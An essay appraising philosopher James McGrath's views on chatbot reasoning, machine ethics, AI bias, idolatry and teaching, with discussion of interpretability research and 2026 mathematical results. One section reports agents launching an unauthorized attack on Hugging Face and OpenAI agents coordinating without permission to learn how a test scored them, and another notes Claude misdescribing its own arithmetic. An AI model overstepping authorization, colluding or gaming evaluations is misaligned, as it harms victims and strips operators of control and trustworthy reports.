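In July 2025 a Reddit user complained that ChatGPT makes false statements and then apologizes. McGrath replied that it imitates speech and "has no mechanism for recognizing facts or information". This began a debate, and he reprints his own comments from it in *Can a Chatbot Reason?* (2025). The other side's comments remain on Reddit.

His opponent cited research by Anthropic on how an LLM reasons. McGrath answered that the patterns of language reflect how people connect concepts, and that a chatbot asked to show its work produces text that would be appropriate if it were doing so. His opponent was not satisfied, and they turned to an experiment in which researchers swapped Texas for California and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This did not surprise McGrath, because Austin appears in relation to Texas much as Sacramento does in relation to California,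 so "when one term is changed, one would expect the other to be changed".

The researchers made the swap inside the model. If they had changed a word in the prompt instead, that would be a good reply. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes the experiment, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin, though the prompt doesn't mention Texas. Inside the model they found "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce Austin. The researchers then used a similar prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they ran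 the Dallas prompt with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated, the model answered Sacramento.

The prompt still said Dallas, so the patterns among its words still pointed to Austin, and McGrath's reply doesn't explain the result. The model had worked out which state Dallas is in and used that to find the capital, which is simple reasoning. The model did learn these connections from human text, and McGrath could return to that earlier point. But people also learn from others where Dallas is, and that doesn't affect whether they reason with it.

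Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes. Even in the Dallas case, the model used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step reasoning. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making its model look sophisticated, and McGrath remarked that the article his opponent shared was really a blog post or press release. But the researchers tested their explanation by intervening in the model, and the output changed as they had predicted.

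In the same research, Anthropic found that Claude declines by default to answer factual questions, and that features for "known entities" turn this default off when a familiar name appears. When researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude said that an unknown person called Michael Batkin plays chess. Claude therefore has a mechanism for recognizing what it knows, contrary to McGrath's first comment, but the mechanism tracks familiarity rather than truth and sometimes misfires. The researchers also found that Claude uses some of the same features for "small" and "opposite" in English, French and Chinese, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only matches words between languages.

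McGrath was right to distrust a chatbot's account of its own work. He predicted that it would give an appropriate-sounding explanation, and Claude does so when asked how it added 36 and 59. It describes carrying the 1, the method taught in school, but it actually estimates the total along one path while another works out the last digit.

In his last comment, McGrath turned to what he saw as the real disagreement. He thought that crucial aspects of human reasoning depend on consciousness, but admitted that this would be hard to prove to a skeptic. He left open whether the ability to manage information had emerged from learning to imitate language, or whether it required special training or self-awareness like ours. He denied, though "not adamantly", that imitation would "consistently" do what human reasoning does, or that it would count as the same thing if it did. He said he was willing to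 be persuaded and reminded readers that he is not a computer scientist.

### Reasoning in late 2026

Developers have since gone much further with special training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward when it succeeds. This training works best where a computer can check the answer. Models trained this way do more than imitate, so their successes can't show what imitation alone would achieve, but they still test what McGrath told readers about chatbots.

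The clearest successes are in mathematics. In December 2026 Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. A Hilbert space has well-defined lengths and angles, and a bounded linear operator is a rule that transforms a space without stretching anything beyond a fixed factor. Claude constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. In *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026), Antipov contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the website Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt the computer-checkable version. The proof passed three separate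 checking programs, and the statement they checked matched the original problem. These programs reject any invalid step, so text that only sounded like a proof would have failed.

The model could not have found the answer in human writing either. The same is true of an earlier result from July, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture, from 1939, implied that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains that Alpöge and the model found such a map in three dimensions that cannot be reversed, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. McGrath wrote in March 2025 that "it is never ever the AI" that provides the information people need. He was discussing literature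 reviews, where this is more plausible, but as a general statement it is now false.

His chess analogy holds up better, because he always allowed that an LLM could make original moves as a chess program does. Mathematics, like chess, has strict rules and a clear way to win. His claim about consistency is harder to judge, and whether it holds depends on the kind of task. The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Newsroom America notes that METR's original plot showed this horizon doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

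However, succeeding half the time is not the same as being consistent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it doesn't report a horizon for 99% success because it would need many more tasks to measure one accurately. It adds that scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The November report also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. McGrath's doubts are therefore better supported for the kind of work done in his own department than for mathematics.

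None of this shows whether the models are conscious. A proof can be valid whether or not its author experienced anything, and METR measures only whether a model completes a task. But the mathematical results challenge McGrath's suggestion that crucial aspects of reasoning depend on consciousness. Either reasoning good enough to solve a famous open problem doesn't require experiences, or the models have them and McGrath would have to ask about their rights.

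## Where he sees the danger and what he advises

McGrath has thought since at least 2018 that people may have more to fear from one another than from machines. He came to this view by working with his Butler colleague Ankur Gupta on how to program a machine to behave ethically. Their article appeared four years before ChatGPT, and they mostly had driverless cars in mind.

### Turning moral rules into algorithms

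McGrath and Gupta (2018), in *Writing a Moral Code*, define a robot as a machine that makes decisions from a fixed set of values in a fixed order of priority. It can learn to serve those values better but, unlike a human being, can't change or reorder them. An algorithm is the series of instructions that takes the robot from its values to an action. In tic-tac-toe, an algorithm can always find the best move. Chess has too many possible positions for that, so a chess program relies on educated guesses about which positions are good. McGrath and Gupta treat a moral code as a guess of this kind, which may be flawed but lets the machine reach a decision.

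They argue that people in moral disputes often share the same values but disagree about which comes first. In the *Analects*, a governor praises a man who testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover up for each other. Presumably both men valued impartiality and family loyalty, but ranked them differently. A programmer faces a similar choice when deciding whether a driverless car should protect its passengers above all or save as many people as possible, whoever they are. Programmers who ignore such questions still make a moral judgment, even if they don't mean to, because a car that can't tell a child from an old man treats their lives as equal.

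The rules McGrath and Gupta examine most closely are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. First, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. Second, it must obey human orders, unless that would break the first law. Third, it must protect itself, unless that would break either of the first two. The cartoonist Randall Munroe imagined the world that would follow from each of the six possible orderings of the laws. McGrath reprinted the cartoon on the blog in *New Article on Artificial Wisdom* (2018) and said it summed up a crucial point of the article. The results are worst when obedience ranks above not harming people, because the robots will then kill for whoever gives the order. McGrath and Gupta infer that "we may have more to fear from one another than from autonomous machines".

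The inference depends on the machine reliably doing what its laws require, which is an assumption in both the cartoon and their definition of a robot. If the machine does this, most of the danger has to come from the people who write the laws or give the orders.

Even in Asimov's order, the laws fail in ordinary cases. A surgeon's incision is an injury, so a surgical robot has to compare the harm of cutting with the harm of leaving a cancer alone, and the laws give no way to do this. Because preventing harm outranks obedience, the robot might also operate by force on a passerby who had cancer and refused treatment. Programmers could let a refusal override the law against harm, but then a man carrying a bomb could order the robot to spare him. A military robot is useless unless it can kill, which seems to abolish the law against harm.

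A strict ranking has another problem, which McGrath and Gupta don't press. If preventing harm always comes before obedience, no command can justify even a tiny risk to anyone, and a robot car would never drive. People usually weigh values instead. McGrath and Gupta give the example of a driver who speeds to get a loved one to the emergency room and accepts the risk of a fine. The same driver probably wouldn't speed past a school because of a sprained ankle. The decision depends on how much of each value is at stake, which a ranking doesn't record.

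McGrath and Gupta do allow for values that nobody can rank. Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared a "partial order." Suppose one string of 0s and 1s outranks another if it is at least as large in every position and larger in at least one. Then 1011 outranks 1001, but neither 0101 nor 0011 outranks the other, because each is larger in one position. Human lives can be like this too, since a parent has no basis for ranking one twin above the other. McGrath and Gupta suggest that a choice between equals may not be a moral question. The car would still have to swerve one way or the other, and its programmers would have to decide how to pick the direction, perhaps at random.

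Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor had proposed a religious solution, based on the theory that God's commands determine what is right. Programmers would give the robot some commands that override all others, and when two commands conflict and neither has priority, the robot would wait for a higher authority. McGrath and Gupta see why this might appeal to programmers but think it is dangerous. People have used the biblical commands to destroy the Canaanites to justify killing far beyond what those commands covered. Nazi soldiers also said they were only following orders. And any supposedly divine command would reach the robot through a human being.

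McGrath and Gupta prefer the reasoning of Jesus, who healed people on the Sabbath, when Jewish law forbids work, and defended this by saying that saving life matters more than the day of rest. The Sabbath law exists for people's good, so applying it in a way that harms someone defeats its purpose. To reason like this, a machine would need to know what a rule is for, and they suspect that nobody can program this in any meaningful sense. A robot that only follows rules will sometimes act badly and may therefore be unsafe. A robot that could set rules aside for good reasons might be safer, but it would essentially be a person, and forcing unbreakable rules on a person is a form of slavery.

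McGrath and Gupta conclude that neither humans nor robots decide well in every situation, and that a machine that does no worse than a human may be good enough. They advise people to settle their priorities in advance, because a driver with a fraction of a second to react can't stop to think about the Good Samaritan, but a car can act in that time on what its makers decided earlier. Agreeing on those priorities will be hard. In a study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, participants thought the most moral car was one that saved the most lives, but they preferred to own one that protected them.

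McGrath and Gupta also want people to judge machines more fairly. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot finds a man and a girl in sinking cars, calculates that the man has a 45 percent chance of survival and the girl 11 percent, and rescues the man. He hates robots from then on, although both he and the girl would have died without this one. McGrath and Gupta think such blame defies reason and mathematics. But the man may have valued the girl's life above his own, and calculating the odds cannot show that he was wrong.

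They write that nobody should expect moral leadership from robots, though less than a year earlier McGrath had found it easy to imagine people asking AIs about God. They also write that a robot "can only implement the values that we embed". This is hard to apply to chatbots, because developers train an LLM instead of giving it an ordered list of values, and they can't be sure exactly what it has learned.

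### Bias, flattery and idolatry

While McGrath and Gupta were working on this project, McGrath gave an interview to IBJ, an Indianapolis business newspaper. He saw nothing wrong with worrying about an AI apocalypse, and said that people who enslave machines more powerful than themselves shouldn't be surprised if they suffer for it. But he called such scenarios "very speculative" and thought that driverless cars and biased data raised more immediate questions. If a 150-year-old company has software work out from its past chief executives what makes a good one, the software will suggest white men, because the company has mostly hired white men. This can happen without any prejudice in the program itself.

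McGrath gave a more recent example in *Five Stages of AI Grief* (January 2026). An AI news tool advertised to conservative Christians labeled articles "Left" when their viewpoint was far from conservative evangelicalism, so that readers could avoid them. He concluded that AI can reinforce biases and never automatically eliminates them.

*My Year With ChatGPT*, apparently also from early 2026, is about the summary ChatGPT generates of a user's year with it. McGrath compares this to YouTube's algorithm, which seems to appreciate his taste in music. Both match patterns in data about him, but ChatGPT also puts the result into words. He thinks this is why some users feel understood by ChatGPT and consider it sentient, or even a friend. He asks readers to imagine the compliments ChatGPT would give at the end of the year to someone who had used it to generate anti-science material. The example is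 hypothetical, but it shows how two harms could combine, because the chatbot would help produce the falsehoods and then praise the person who spread them.

In the same post he calls relying on a chatbot for medical advice "a really terrible idea", because chatbots imitate speech and will always make mistakes. In January he had linked to a report of OpenAI's claim that more than 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare advice every day. McGrath doesn't compare this with what they would do otherwise, which partly determines whether it is a mistake, since some people can't see a doctor.

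When he discusses jobs, McGrath supposes for the sake of argument that chatbots are accurate 92 percent of the time. An employer would then have to decide whether to accept about one wrong answer in twelve from a chatbot that costs much less than an employee. He expects the answer to be yes in some areas and "absolutely not" in others. If a job has ten steps, each with an independent 92 percent chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 43 percent of the time.

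By September 2026 McGrath was stating his main worry in religious terms. In *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), he writes that he is more worried that people will "treat the work of their hands as divine" than that a conscious AI will turn against them. The phrase is biblical language for idolatry. Isaiah describes a man who burns half a log to cook his dinner and worships the other half, and Psalm 115 mocks idols that have mouths but cannot speak. The psalm's complaint doesn't quite fit a chatbot, which does answer. McGrath can reply that it only imitates speech and that there is nobody behind the words.

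A few people do worship AI. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church called Way of the Future for this purpose. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he closed it in February 2021 and donated its last $172,000 or so, then announced a revival in November 2023, saying that a "couple thousand people" were joining him. That is a tiny group compared with the number of people who use chatbots.

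Other Christians find idolatry in the AI industry itself. Christianity Today's *The Silicon Calf* (2025) compares artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at almost any mental task, to the golden calf the Israelites made in the desert. Its evidence includes a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI systems would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027. But an ambitious forecast is not worship, because events can confirm or refute it, and this one looks less fanciful now that AI has settled famous problems in mathematics.

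McGrath's worry is easier to support if idolatry includes giving a machine authority it hasn't earned. A churchgoer who trusts ChatGPT over a linguist about ancient Sumerian is doing this, though he would never pray to it.

### AI agents and the people in charge

A week later McGrath wrote about AI agents, which use software to carry out tasks and have some freedom in how they do so. In *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he points to "the Humans Holding the Keys" and tells readers that this is not Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that turns on its makers.

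Many people were worried about a machine revolt at the time. According to Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, an Anthropic researcher had said in early September that there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. In July, a swarm of agents had launched an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had coordinated without permission, apparently mainly to learn how a test was scoring them.

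An agent can pursue a forbidden goal without being conscious, just as McGrath himself argues that a chess program can play to win without wanting to. If agents feel nothing, they won't rebel out of resentment, but they may still act against their operators' wishes, and an attack by them would harm its victims just as much.

McGrath can reply that people built these agents, trained them to succeed at tasks and chose to run them. This is a good answer to anyone who blames the machine, and it fits the 2018 article's call for people to take responsibility for the agents they create. But it doesn't explain how the people in charge can control a system that does things they neither ordered nor foresaw. In Munroe's cartoon, robots kill because someone tells them to. The July attack was unauthorized, so good intentions among the people in charge would not have been enough to prevent it. The operators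 would have needed a way to detect what the agents were doing and stop them in time.

Idolatry could make this harder, since people who put too much faith in an agent are less likely to check its work.

### What he tells teachers

McGrath mainly advises teaching people what the tools can and cannot do. This helps most when the user makes the mistake. A student who knows that a chatbot isn't a friend may be less likely to trust its medical advice, but users of Hugging Face could not have protected themselves by understanding LLMs better.

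When McGrath announced *Real Intelligence* (2025), the free online book he wrote with Gupta, he said that teachers' panic and despair came from a widespread misunderstanding of the technology. The book explains the technology and then suggests assignments that work even when students have chatbots, so that teachers don't have to police their use. The press release addresses the objection that such a book will soon be out of date by saying that the book's methods would improve learning even if AI disappeared tomorrow. That may be true, but the release also promises assignments that make cheating less practical, and this depends on chatbots' limitations, which keep shrinking.

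In *Five Stages of AI Grief*, McGrath sorts his colleagues' reactions into Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stages of grief. Under denial he puts the argument that chatbots are especially bad for the environment. He thinks the people who make it confuse training a model with using one, fail to compare chatbots with services such as Netflix, and hope someone will outlaw the technology. He also describes depressed teachers who talk of quitting and angry ones who distrust all their students. Many teachers will recognize themselves in this, but the scheme makes opposition look like a phase they need to get through. Some teachers may have good reasons for objecting to chatbots, and guessing at their motives doesn't answer those reasons.

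He is more persuasive about AI detectors, which he classes as bargaining and calls "snake oil". They produce false positives and don't show why they flagged a text. With a plagiarism checker, a teacher can look at the matching passages and see that some are quotations or book titles, but a teacher who fails a student because of an AI detector has no such evidence to check. McGrath is less critical of handwritten exams, which he thinks suit some classes, though not online ones.

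Accepting chatbots, for him, means recognizing that they are here to stay, as chalkboards and Wikipedia were. It does not mean believing the companies' promises or letting AI grade papers. He wants teachers to show students how unreliable a chatbot's information can be, and he came across an example while writing the post. When he looked up a student protest over chalkboards at Yale in 1830, Google's AI overview mixed it up with more recent events. He also quotes Lance Eaton, who wrote that what AI could deliver was "still incredibly limited", a judgment that was out of date within the year. A lesson based on a list of current failures will also date quickly, but the habit of checking an answer against its source will remain useful to students.

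McGrath experiments with the tools himself and tells other teachers to do the same. In August 2026 he published *Generative AI Statements For Syllabuses*, a set of statements that colleagues could copy, and said that AI's role in producing them was even more interesting.

In *Brian Bennett interviews James McGrath about Real Intelligence*, Brett (2026) picks out a point about fairness from the interview, which is that students with enough money could always pay someone to write their papers. Brett therefore asks whose cheating professors worried about before everyone had a chatbot. McGrath reminds professors that their job is to teach students, not police them. Still, free cheating will tempt far more students than cheating that costs hundreds of dollars, and if enough of them do it, grades will no longer show who has learned anything.

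Brett also asks what kind of assignment would show teachers how a student reached a judgment. In January, McGrath suggested having students write in shared folders or in an editor that records each revision, so that the teacher can follow the work. An AI agent could fake such a record by typing a draft a few sentences at a time and going back to correct it. A student would find it harder to fake a conversation in which the teacher asks why the argument changed between drafts.
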